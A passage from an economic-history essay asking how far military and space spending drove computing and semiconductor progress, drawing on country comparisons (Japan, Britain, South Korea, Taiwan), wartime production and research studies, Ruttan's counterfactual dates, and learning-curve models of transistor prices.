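Morris argues in *A Review of UK Government Involvement in the Field of Semiconductor Technology* that Britain's Ministry of Defence mainly wanted to obtain the devices it needed, not to help the industry. Its contracts encouraged companies to make short runs of expensive, specialised parts. Manufacturers gain little experience from small orders for chips that nobody else wants. Apollo's engineers, by contrast, had ordered one simple circuit in very large numbers.

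Britain had less military funding than the United States and spent it in ways that did less for production. We can't tell from Britain's history which difference mattered more.

### Japan

Japan kept its defence spending at around 1 percent of national income for most of the Cold War. Its chip industry grew by supplying consumer electronics, telephones and computers. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) reports that by 1960 Japan was the largest producer of transistors and had half of the American market for portable radios.

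Japanese companies made semiconductors under American licences and sent researchers to the United States to study production. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) required foreign firms that licensed technology in Japan to offer it to every Japanese company that asked. This spread know-how among competitors, much as the American military's second-source rule did. MITI also protected the home market from foreign competition.

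In 1975 a senior member of Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), Japan's national telephone company, visited IBM and left believing that IBM had a chip that could store about a million binary digits (one megabit). In *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*, Fransman (2009) says this visit was the immediate cause of a new government programme. Japan's main computer companies set up a joint laboratory to study very large scale integration (VLSI).

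Negrine and colleagues put the Japanese government's contribution to the programme at about $150 million, while CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* puts it at $300 million. Even the higher figure is only a third of what the Pentagon later spent on VHSIC, before adjusting for inflation. The Japanese programme focused on manufacturing methods that companies could use for commercial chips.

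Japanese companies then took over the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that most computers use as main memory. They were the first to sell chips that stored 64 kilobits, and then 256 kilobits. Their share of world DRAM sales rose from about 25 percent in 1978 to about 80 percent in 1987. Across all types of chip, Japan's share grew from roughly a quarter in 1980 to 48 percent in 1986, when it passed the United States.

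It isn't clear how much of this was due to the programme. Fransman finds that Japan had already narrowed the technology gap considerably by 1976, and Negrine and colleagues note that companies did not send their best people to joint projects. Japanese manufacturers also had long-term bank loans to pay for new factories, and NTT bought large numbers of chips as it expanded the telephone network. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says that many American computer makers chose Japanese memory for its quality. Market share also rose partly because some US firms moved their investment from memory into other chips.

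Japan's aircraft industry did depend on defence orders, and it had much less success with civilian products. In the late 1950s MITI backed the YS-11 airliner. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, explains that aircraft manufacturers saw civilian planes as a sideline to their steady military business. A state-backed company paid them their expenses plus a profit for each part, as the Defence Agency did for military aircraft, so they had little reason to cut costs. The company lost 14.5 billion yen in the 1970 financial year alone.

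MITI's policy for mainframe computers, which let firms cooperate on development and sales but compete in production, worked much better. But Shimamoto attributes the difference to the design of the policies, and the effect of that design would be hard to separate from the effect of defence orders.

### Did Japan rely on American defence spending?

Japan succeeded without much military demand of its own partly because the American military had already paid for the early stages of development. American military and space orders had supported silicon transistors and the first integrated circuits while both were expensive, and Japanese companies could license the results after much of the risk had gone.

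But some of the most important technology they used came from private research. AT&T had developed the transistor with its own money, and the antitrust suit was only one of its reasons for sharing it. According to Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (1999), the company also expected other firms to make improvements that it could use in its telephone business. It expected these improvements to be worth more than the income it gave up by sharing the transistor.

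The reply also does more to explain how Japan caught up than why it took the lead in memory. Japanese firms could license the basic technology, but they reached the market first with the 256-kilobit chip, so there was no finished American one to buy and copy. By then American chipmakers no longer had a large military market to push them ahead, and Japanese chipmakers had never had one.

Langlois and Steinmueller argue that a country does well when the demand its companies face suits the skills they already have, and they warn against treating Japan's success as proof that one industrial system is better than another. American missile makers wanted small, reliable circuits at almost any price, while Japanese electronics companies wanted large numbers of cheap, reliable ones. Both kinds of demand gave manufacturers useful experience, but at different stages of the technology's development.

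### South Korea, Taiwan and the difference between leading and catching up

South Korea and Taiwan had large armed forces for their size, but their chip companies grew mainly by selling to commercial customers, many of them abroad. In 1986, the United States made Japan accept minimum prices for memory chips, and South Korean firms such as Samsung gained customers by selling theirs for less. Taiwanese firms specialised in making chips designed by other companies. According to Negrine and colleagues, only Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC can now make the most advanced chips on a commercial scale.

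Howell (2003), in *Competing Programs*, finds that government promotion played an important role in every country where a semiconductor industry emerged. Japan and its neighbours are therefore evidence that a country can develop this industry without large military orders, but not that it can do so without public support.

The Soviet Union had a large defence budget throughout the period and still fell behind in computing, so a large budget was not enough. There is less evidence about whether large military orders for computers would have been enough, because the Soviet armed forces did not make better computers a high priority. Britain's experience with Colossus suggests that even a successful military computer may do little for industry if the government keeps it secret.

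Countries could also reach the frontier without military demand once the technology existed. Japan led the world in memory chips without it, and Taiwan and South Korea now make some of the most advanced chips. These countries joined an industry whose customers already knew how they could use chips. Their companies could also use Moore's law to predict roughly what the next product would have to do.

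The first manufacturers had neither advantage. Of the cases here, LEO came closest to a purely civilian start, but even Lyons borrowed from a military project. No country in this comparison went from vacuum tubes to mass-produced integrated circuits without either military orders or technology from a country that had such orders. Military demand was therefore plausibly important at the beginning, but we can't tell from this comparison how long civilian buyers would have taken to make the same start.

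## What do statistical studies find about defence research and innovation?

Comparing countries leaves too many possible causes, so economists have looked for times when military spending changed for reasons unrelated to technology. They need such cases because governments favour research fields that look promising, and those fields might have advanced quickly anyway. If the armed forces start paying for electronics research just as electronics starts to advance quickly, spending and progress will rise together whether or not the money helped.

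Purchases raise a similar problem, because orders may lower prices but low prices also attract orders. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on an early study of wartime aircraft factories, Chodorow-Reich (2021) listed "causality in all directions" among the difficulties of the subject.

### How falling prices can imitate a learning curve

In 2014 Nordhaus, who compiled the long series on the cost of computing, published a small model of this problem. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use it to explain why ordinary learning curves are unreliable. Let f be the yearly logarithmic rate at which costs fall, and q the rate at which output grows. Costs fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to output, and b is the rate of learning, as in the learning curve. Demand would grow at a rate d if prices stayed constant, and it rises by another ε percent for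 each 1 percent fall in price. If output grows exponentially, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so

f = a + bq

q = d + εf.

An economist who compares costs with cumulative output, and ignores a, will take f / q to be the rate of learning. Solving the two equations gives

f / q = (a + bd) / (d + aε),

which equals b only if a is zero.

Suppose producers learn nothing from experience, so b is zero, but costs still fall by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that demand would grow by 20 percent a year at constant prices, and that ε is 1. Output then grows by 30 percent a year, and the apparent rate of learning is 10/30, or 0.33. Each doubling of output appears to cut costs by 21 percent, about what the engineer Theodore Wright reported for aircraft in 1936.

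Adding a time trend to the analysis usually doesn't separate the two causes, because cumulative output grows so smoothly that its logarithm is also nearly a straight line. Economists then can't tell from the data which cause lowered the cost.

### Wartime production

The Second World War was an exception because the American armed forces ordered equipment they needed in battle, and cost mattered little. In March 1942 the War Production Board set three criteria for placing contracts. Speed of delivery came first, followed by keeping the best factories free for the hardest products and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. The board did not mention price. Orders also rose steeply and then levelled off or fell, so output did not follow a smooth exponential curve.

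Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Production had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. That suggests the saving came from accumulated experience, or something else that improved with time, rather than the scale of production.

Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets to separate the effect of experience from that of time. The table shows their estimates, converted into the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative output, after allowing for the time trend.

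| Data | Number of series | Fall with each doubling | Share of total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, mainly aircraft | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, all kinds of equipment | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concluded, as its prepublication version had, that experience and the time trend were about equally important.

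The evidence that experience reduces labour is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces total cost. Aircraft factories were improving unusually fast, and some of them probably saved labour by installing more machinery, which also costs money. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the margin of error is then very wide.

The time trend also doesn't show what would have happened without the war. It includes everything that lowered costs independently of a product's own output, and some of that may have come from military research or lessons learned in other war factories. Conversely, some of the apparent effect of experience may come from research that manufacturers did as production grew.

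Another difficulty in applying these results to computing is that most wartime factories made large numbers of a fixed design. Boeing froze the basic design of its B-17 bomber after building only 134 of the 6,981 covered by one study. Computer makers replace their designs every few years, and much of the fall in the cost of computing comes from the new designs.

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) looked more closely at aircraft factories and found that the older method of measuring learning was misleading, because productivity at the plants that received large orders had been rising before the orders arrived. The government seems to have favoured plants that were already improving.

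Ilzetzki's solution was to use the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. If the military decided it needed more bombers, demand rose at every bomber plant, including the less efficient ones. He had data on 61 plants making 83 aircraft models. In a 2023 version of the study, he estimated that 1 percent more demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, after allowing for how intensively the plant used its equipment.

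Plants that were already busy at the start of the war gained 60 to 100 percent more than the others in the year after an increase in demand. The busy plants couldn't easily add shifts or make their staff work longer, so they had to find better methods. They subcontracted more work and did more to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki also found some evidence that they were quicker to replace assembly done almost by hand with production lines. The plants with the largest wartime output patented more in the following decade.

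Fairchild was under similar pressure when it raised its yields for Apollo. If chip factories responded like aircraft factories, early military and space orders raised productivity more than their size alone suggests, because the industry was short of capacity. Similar orders would raise productivity much less at a factory with idle machines.

### Wartime research contracts

Research funding might have longer-lasting effects than purchases, because other people can use the results. The largest wartime research funder was the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which opposed ENIAC. Between 1940 and 1945 it signed 2,254 contracts with companies and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

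Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, examined patenting after OSRD funding ended. They grouped patents into clusters by county and technology, calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, and tracked patenting in all the clusters from 1930 to 1970.

Before 1940, patenting had grown at the same rate in clusters with large and small OSRD shares. After a brief fall at the end of the war, it grew faster where the share was large. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with about 20 percent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents than clusters with no funding, relative to their pre-war levels.

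The change was especially large in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory. Communications patents there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to their prewar level. By 1965 they had reached more than ten times that level. Nationally, electrical and electronic technologies accounted for most of the effect. Almost all of the effect was in the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. OSRD's money made existing centres of invention grow faster but did not create new ones.

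Gross and Sampat considered whether Cold War contracts could explain why the effect lasted. The effect was about as large in clusters that received little government funding after the war as in those that received a lot. It also didn't depend on the original contractors or on patents that cited OSRD's inventions. New firms appeared in the funded clusters, and established firms moved research there. We would expect this if a concentration of engineers, suppliers and universities makes the next invention easier.

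The agency may still have chosen technologies that were about to take off. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects to win the war, not for their commercial promise, and the matching trends before 1940 support their argument. But those trends can't show whether electronics would have boomed in the same counties after 1945 without the agency's funding.

The comparison between clusters also overstates the national gain, because some of the research had moved from one place to another. To estimate the effect on the whole country, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. After the war, patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded most heavily grew over 50 percent more in the United States than in the other two countries. This comparison accounts for general differences between the countries, but not for differences that mainly affected electronics. The United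 States had a much larger Cold War electronics budget, so we can't attribute the whole gap to wartime research.

The funded clusters' advantage in patenting was still growing twenty-five years after the war. It rose from 20 percent in 1960 to 30 percent in 1970, so their patenting relative to other places grew by about 0.8 percent a year. This is not an estimate of the effect on overall economic growth.

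### Crowding in and crowding out

Defence research can displace, or "crowd out", private research. A company may let the government pay for a project it had planned to do anyway, or lose the engineers it needs to a military contractor. Defence research can also "crowd in" private research, meaning that companies spend more of their own money because the government's work has made their research more worthwhile. For example, defence research may solve a basic problem that no single company would pay to solve. The dispute over the SEMATECH consortium was about which of these effects occurred.

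Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied defence research and innovation in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in French companies. Governments may support industries that are already expanding their research, so the researchers used only the changes in government funding that they could predict from changes in defence research. Defence budgets usually respond to wars and politics, so these changes are less likely to reflect an industry's prospects.

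*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* found that 10 percent more government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more private research in the same industry or company. The effect can be large in dollars because companies often spend more on research than the government does. If an industry's companies spend $400 million and the government spends $100 million, a 10 percent increase in government funding costs $10 million and a 5 percent increase in private research adds $20 million, so each extra government dollar brings in two private ones.

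The estimated increase in private research depends on the version of the study. ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute, reports an increase of 4.3 percent from an earlier version that used the rise in defence research after 2001. Some of the extra spending may also go to higher salaries rather than more research, since companies compete for the same engineers. But Moretti and colleagues found that the additional private research raised productivity.

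They also found spillovers between countries. When one government funded more research in an industry, private research in that industry rose in other countries. Comparing the United States with Japan could therefore make American military research look less useful than it was.

### Defence and civilian research since 1948

Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, raises the concern that the single programmes examined in much of the earlier work may not be typical of government research. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore studied the whole American economy in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025). They tracked business productivity for up to fifteen years after changes in the research budgets of five federal departments and agencies. Productivity means the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital.

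They read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made each large change in research funding between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 of the 257 changes because those were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus. They also controlled for the share prices of technology, manufacturing and health companies. If investors could already see that a technology was promising, those prices should have risen before the government acted.

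Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when new civilian funding increased the government's total stock of research by 1 percent, business productivity was about 0.2 percent higher after eight to fifteen years. When defence research increased, productivity rose between about two and eight years later but then fell back, and they found no reliable long-term gain.

Private research followed a similar course. About five years after an increase in defence research, the stock of private research had risen by as much as 85 cents per additional defence dollar. The effect later reversed, and private research fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. A study that follows companies for only a few years would therefore find strong crowding in, while a longer one could find none. This may explain part of the difference from the results of Moretti and colleagues, although they also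 studied other countries and used a different method.

Defence and civilian research funding also paid for different work. At the peak, about 66 cents of each additional defence dollar went on developing products, mostly for the military. Up to 32 cents of each additional civilian dollar went on basic research, which others can use more widely. Defence research is also more often secret. VHSIC had both disadvantages, since it developed military chips and was subject to export controls.

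Still, these results don't show that defence research is useless. Fieldhouse and Mertens separated defence research from civilian research and allowed for spending on roads, schools and other infrastructure. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in the government's research stock raised productivity by 0.10 percent if the increase was civilian. For defence the estimate was −0.07 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.40. The data are therefore consistent with defence research lowering productivity, or raising it by four times the civilian estimate.

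Fifteen years may also be too short for the benefits of defence research to appear, as Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge. In Gross and Sampat's data, the effect of wartime research was larger after twenty-five years than after fifteen. Fieldhouse and Mertens's data start in 1948, so they leave out the war, and they average the early Cold War with decades in which the military was borrowing technology from civilian industry.

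They also count NASA as civilian, and its budget accounts for the largest part of the civilian increases. NASA's research raised productivity by about as much as other civilian research. Much of what the Apollo programme did for electronics would therefore count as a benefit of civilian research, even though NASA was created because of the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico reached a more favourable conclusion about military spending in 2025. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, they found that military build-ups raise output and productivity in the long run because a larger share of government spending then goes to research. Their study did not separate defence research from civilian research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research also rises, by up to 93 cents for each extra dollar spent on defence research. Some of the long-term benefit of a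 military build-up may therefore come from the civilian research that accompanies it.

In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens report that the cuts in recent rounds of deficit reduction fell mainly on defence research. They expect cuts to civilian research to do more harm.

### Narrow and open contracts

The way the military writes contracts may matter as much as the amount it spends. The US Air Force gives small companies research awards through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. It used to invite proposals on very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

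Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Opening Up Military Innovation*. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the study compared companies ranked just above the cutoff for winning with those just below it. These companies should be very similar, except that those above the cutoff received the money. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the benefit of an award, because good companies are more likely to win. The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before.

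In a 2024 version, Howell and colleagues give these effects of winning an open award:

| Outcome by early 2023 | Increase in probability |
|---|---|
| A later defence contract outside the programme | 11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | 12 percentage points |
| A patent | 8.9 percentage points |
| A highly original patent | 7 percentage points |

The awards on specific topics did not improve any of these outcomes. They mainly made a company more likely to win another award from the same programme. Competition from the open programme can't explain this result, since the older awards had shown no benefit before 2018 either.

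Open competitions did better partly because they attracted companies that were younger and more often based in places like Silicon Valley. But open awards also helped companies that had previously applied for specific topics. Among the conventional awards, those on broader topics led to more patenting.

Howell and colleagues think that open awards worked because companies could offer the military something it didn't know about, often a product they were already developing for civilian customers. An award also showed investors that a very large buyer was interested. Howell and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca, which found that defence research contracts increase private research because they can lead to later orders without competition. IBM similarly paid to develop the 701 because it expected government sales.

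With integrated circuits, too, Texas Instruments and Fairchild did better by pursuing their own ideas than Westinghouse did by pursuing the Air Force's. But narrow requirements sometimes work, and Whirlwind's requirements led to core memory. The Air Force study covers small awards and follows companies for only about five years, so it provides little evidence about projects as large as Whirlwind.

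### Applying the results to computing

None of these studies measured the price of computation. Most measured patents, research spending or the productivity of whole industries, and a large improvement in computing might barely affect those figures. Suppose that computers make up 1 percent of business output, and that a 1 percent increase in defence research makes them 10 percent cheaper to produce. This large effect on computing would raise overall productivity by only about 0.1 percent, which Fieldhouse and Mertens could not have distinguished from zero.

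Gross and Sampat's study is the most relevant, because OSRD funded a large share of the wartime patents in semiconductors and electrical computing as well as radar. But their data on OSRD contracts don't include ENIAC, which the Army paid for. Their results are better evidence that military research built up American electronics in general than that it produced the computer.

The wartime production studies are more directly useful because they can help correct the estimate that integrated circuits would have cost 1.9 times as much at the end of 1965 without government orders. That estimate was based on the assumption that experience caused the whole fall in cost. If experience caused only half of the fall, as Lafond and colleagues found on average for military equipment, the chips would have cost about 1.4 times as much. The lowest and highest shares in their three sets of data give a range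 of 1.3 to 1.5.

Chips may have depended more on experience than tanks and aircraft did, because early yields were so low. But some of the improvement came from research and from methods developed for ordinary transistors, so the original figure of 1.9 is probably too high.

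## Would computing have grown as fast without defence money?

Historians can only estimate how computing would have developed without the Cold War, using what they know of the people and companies involved. Kenneth Flamm thought the modern computer would probably have appeared without military demand, but that "the pace of development would have been far slower". Paul Edwards estimated that American computers would have come at least a decade later without the money and urgency of the war. The economist Vernon Ruttan reports both opinions in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) and thinks progress would have been even slower than they suggest.

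Flamm and Edwards make different claims. If computing would have grown more slowly without military demand, then that demand raised its growth rate, whereas a delay of a decade would mean only that military demand gave computing an earlier start. In an extract from his book read out in The Cache Flush's podcast episode *The Closed World* (2023), Edwards also calls the American armed forces the most important driver of digital computing from the early 1940s until the early 1960s.

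### Ruttan's alternative history

Ruttan's argument is mainly about companies. He thinks that without SAGE, IBM would have been too cautious and Remington Rand too short of money to make the investments needed for large commercial computers, at least for many years. He defines military procurement broadly, to include research and the work of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, and he may overestimate how much the early industry depended on it. In a lecture based on the book, Ruttan put defence-related purchases at almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960, but the share is 48 percent in the government figures that Slomovic reprints.

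Ruttan also wrote a short history of computing in a world where neither the Second World War nor the Cold War affected commercial technology. He admits that the dates are subjective. The table compares some of them with the actual dates.

| Development | Ruttan's date without military demand | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial electronic computer | 1960 | 1951 | 9 years |
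| Integrated circuit of Noyce's type | 1968 | 1959 | 9 years |
| Minicomputer | 1980 | Mid-1960s | About 15 years |
| Microcomputer | 1983 | 1975 | 8 years |
| Processor for routing messages between computers | 1992 | 1969 | 23 years |
| Web browser | 2002 | 1990 | 12 years |

The delays vary but do not grow steadily. The microcomputer arrives eight years late, a slightly shorter delay than the first commercial computer's. So although Ruttan gives the military more credit than Flamm or Edwards does, his dates fit something close to a level effect. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a nine-year delay would leave it about 23 times lower at any given date, but it would grow just as quickly.

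Some of his dates seem too late. He puts the first commercial use of the transistor in 1965, eighteen years after Bell Laboratories invented it. Bell had paid for the research because AT&T wanted better telephone equipment, so the company seems unlikely to have waited that long to use the result. His delay for the integrated circuit is also much longer than the one to three years estimated from the sales figures, partly because he also assumes no military support for computers and transistors.

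### Antitrust and patents

Mowery agrees that federal money mattered a great deal, but thinks its influence was strongest in the early years and depended on other policies. One antitrust settlement opened AT&T's transistor patents, and another, in 1956, required IBM to license its patents at low royalties. In 1968, under the threat of another antitrust case, IBM began to price its software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies a chance to compete. The United States also let in imported hardware fairly freely. Governments in Western Europe and Japan protected their own manufacturers, so customers there paid more for computers and adopted them more slowly.

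Nobody had planned these policies together, and most of them had little to do with defence. This makes Ruttan's question harder to answer, because some of the progress that followed military spending must have come from how easily new companies could enter the industry. If patents had been strong, AT&T and IBM might have kept much more of the technology to themselves, even with the same military budgets.

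The history of two programming languages supports Mowery's view that military influence faded. The Defense Department required the general-purpose computers it bought to support COBOL, a language for business programs, and it was such a large customer that COBOL spread throughout civilian business. In 1984 it unveiled Ada, which it wanted all defence software to be written in, and hoped that commercial programmers would adopt it too. Few did, partly because so much defence software was already written in other languages, but also because commercial developers had much less reason than before to follow the Pentagon.

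### Inventions that several groups made at once

If several groups were close to the same invention, losing one of them should not have delayed it for long. In the late 1930s George Stibitz at Bell Laboratories built binary calculators from telephone relays, and John Atanasoff built a binary electronic adder. NCR's engineers based their work on fast electronic counters that the British physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams had built to detect nuclear particles. Two companies invented the integrated circuit within about a year of each other, and three groups worked on magnetic-core memory at about the same time.

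But these inventions were not all independent. According to *Military Roots*, in 1941 Atanasoff demonstrated his adder to John Mauchly, who later proposed ENIAC. Governments had also paid for much of the technology the inventors shared. Fast computers need circuits that can handle rapid electrical pulses, and radar research in the 1930s and during the war had greatly improved these circuits. Mauchly's partner, J. Presper Eckert, said that his experience with radar electronics had been crucial.

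The argument also covers little of what happens after an invention. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that the necessary knowledge existed, but somebody still had to spend years making the machines reliable enough to sell. NCR, for example, had a working prototype in 1940 but went back to office machines after the war.

How important military research looks depends partly on how far back a historian goes. In the 1960s, the Defense Department's HINDSIGHT study traced the research behind twenty weapons systems over about two decades and found that military needs had motivated most of it. Two studies for the National Science Foundation covered a longer period and gave more credit to earlier science that had no military purpose. The two conclusions in this dispute, which Ruttan describes, are compatible, because civilian science may have made the computer possible and the military may have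 determined when it was built.

Vahrenkamp (2018) argues that mathematicians pushed for fast digital computers to serve the universities, while Cold War weapons research mostly used analogue machines. This is hard to reconcile with the weapons laboratories' early orders for digital computers, or with the first program run on ENIAC, which simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. The mathematicians may well have wanted digital computers more than the generals did, but the armed forces paid for most of the early machines.

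### Engineers who could have done something else

Defence projects also used engineers and money that might have gone into civilian work. Crooked Timber's *War and technological progress* (2015) objects that people who credit war with speeding up technology ignore this opportunity cost. Ruttan lists several critics who argued during the Cold War that military research had slowed industrial progress by drawing away scientists and engineers.

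The transistor is probably the best example. The engineers' organisation IEEE-USA argues that the Second World War delayed its invention. Bell Laboratories began looking for a solid-state amplifier in 1936, but from 1939 it moved the researchers to other projects. They resumed the work in 1945 and had a working transistor by the end of 1947.

The Second World War may have delayed the transistor's invention, but probably by less than the roughly six years that work was interrupted, because Bell's researchers benefited from wartime work on germanium for radar. The Cold War then sped up the transistor's manufacture. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, according to Ruttan's lecture. IEEE-USA also acknowledges that military customers helped to make the transistor cheap enough to sell widely.

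A fair comparison can't simply subtract everything the military paid for, because some of the same people would have worked on electronics anyway, perhaps for AT&T or NCR. But nobody knows how many, or whether their employers would have accepted the losses that military sponsors did.

### Why the effect of a large order fades

The learning curve gives a more precise way to compare a temporary burst of spending with a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose cumulative output Q grows at a logarithmic rate g:

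Q = Q₀ exp(gt).

Putting this into the learning curve, cost = aQ^(−b), gives

cost = aQ₀^(−b) exp(−bgt),

so costs fall at a rate of b times g. A single military order for X units at the start adds X to cumulative output at every later date. The effect on cost is

cost with the order / cost without it = [1 + X / (Q₀ exp(gt))]^(−b).

A single defence order adds a fixed amount to the industry's cumulative output, so its effect on costs shrinks as other output grows. Suppose the order equals everything the industry has made so far, cumulative output otherwise grows by 58 percent a year, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 25 percent. The order then lowers costs by 25 percent at first, but by only about 2 percent after five years and 0.1 percent after ten.

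This leaves out the civilian customers whom lower prices attract. Let ε again be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent, and suppose that an order has left cumulative output slightly higher than it would have been, by x percent. Costs are then about bx percent lower, and yearly sales bεx percent higher. To maintain the lead, yearly sales would also have to be x percent higher. If bε is less than 1, they fall short, and the lead shrinks at a rate of

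g(1 − bε) a year.

If bε were 1 or more, the extra civilian sales would preserve the lead or even increase it, so a single large order could change the industry permanently.

Research can have a longer-lasting effect than a purchase order because its results remain useful however much the industry grows. Core memory, for example, stayed in use for most of two decades. But unless a discovery also speeds up later inventions, it raises the level of computing power without raising its long-run growth rate.

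### Transistor prices from 1968 to 2002

Figures that Kurzweil quotes for the semiconductor industry make it possible to estimate how much learning could have contributed. From 1968 to 2002, the number of transistors shipped grew at a logarithmic rate of about 58 percent a year, while the average price of a transistor fell by about 45 percent a year. When shipments grow exponentially, cumulative output grows at the same rate. Tilton's estimates of learning for early semiconductors, a fall of 20 to 30 percent with each doubling, then give these results:

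| Fall in cost with each doubling | b | Yearly fall due to learning | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 19% | 41% |
| 25% | 0.42 | 24% | 53% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 30% | 66% |

Learning would therefore explain roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the fall in price. The remaining 15 to 26 percentage points a year must have come from something else, such as research on making transistors smaller.

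Comparing price directly with cumulative output would give a fall of 42 percent with each doubling, far more than Tilton found. We would expect this difference if prices were also falling for reasons unrelated to experience. Tilton's estimates may include some of those unrelated falls too, so even two-fifths could be too high.

The same figures suggest that the effect of a large order would have faded. Unless demand would have shrunk at constant prices, ε was at most 58/45, or about 1.3. That makes bε at most 0.41 to 0.66, so a lead from extra orders would have halved every three and a half years or faster.

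Military purchases do not seem to have made prices fall faster in this period either. The government bought 37 percent of integrated circuits in 1968 and a much smaller share by 2002, so commercial sales grew slightly faster than total sales. Without the government's purchases, and with commercial ones unchanged, cumulative output grows by about 59 percent a year instead of 58. This estimate treats shares of sales as shares of transistors, which is only roughly right, but a better measure would not change the result much.

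### The rising cost of Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They divided the research spending of semiconductor companies and equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They compared that number with the growth rate of Moore's law, which they took to be a steady 35 percent a year.

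By this measure, progress per researcher fell by 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. The result depends on which research is counted. The number of researchers rose eightfold when Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, and 26-fold when they used a broader measure. Both measures cover only companies, so the true increase was smaller if universities and government laboratories did a larger share of the work in 1971 than in 2014.

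Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that there was never good reason to expect a fixed number of researchers to keep doubling the density of chips. Chips were already millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling unsurprisingly took more work. This is a reasonable objection to calling the result a puzzle, but research still increased eighteenfold. In Kurzweil's second model, where the growth rate is proportional to spending, that increase would have made progress eighteen times as fast.

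If research productivity fell entirely because each improvement makes the next one harder, a burst of military research that put the industry ahead would also bring it to the harder problems sooner. By this estimate, the industry's lead would shrink by about 6.8 percent a year and halve in about ten years. The lead could last longer if research became harder for some other reason.

Under these assumptions, even a permanent increase in research would raise the growth rate only temporarily. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that the industry's research effort doubled about every ten years. If that effort had been twice as large at every date, the industry would eventually have been ten years ahead, but growth would then have returned to 35 percent a year.

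Mowery reports that the federal government paid for nearly a quarter of semiconductor research in the late 1950s. If that share had continued, losing it with no private money to replace it would eventually have put the industry about four years behind. This estimate is rough because it applies rates from after 1971 to an earlier period, but it is well short of the delay of a decade or so in Ruttan's alternative history.

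### How Moore's law became a target

Companies kept increasing their research partly because they expected their competitors to keep up with Moore's law. When Gordon Moore revised his forecast in 1975, he doubted that anybody was planning a business around it. But by the mid-1980s the pace he forecast had become a target, and companies that missed it lost out to competitors.

In the race to sell 64-kilobit memory chips, most American manufacturers tried to introduce new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. Their Japanese competitors improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier, so they could make large quantities and cut their prices before most of the American chips were ready. In the past, delays at a few American companies might have held up the whole generation of chips. Now a company that was late lost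 its customers, and it risked being late if it tried to advance too far at once.

Military orders may have had a lasting effect by setting a higher target than a civilian industry would have set for itself. Moore based his original projection on chips from 1962 to 1965, when the government was buying most of them. If the industry had improved more slowly in those years, he would have projected slower growth, and companies might later have planned for it.

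I think treating Moore's law as a target is unlikely to have sped up growth much. Moore lengthened his predicted doubling time from one year to two when he expected progress to slow, so the target followed what engineers could do. Companies also had to pay for the research needed to meet it, and they could afford this only because they expected enough customers to buy the next chip.

### When the effect could have lasted

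Military demand could have made a permanent difference if no commercial market would ever have developed without it. Suppose early integrated circuits cost twice as much as any civilian customer would pay, and only making more of them could lower the cost. Without military buyers, manufacturers would sell none, learn nothing from production, and never bring the price down.

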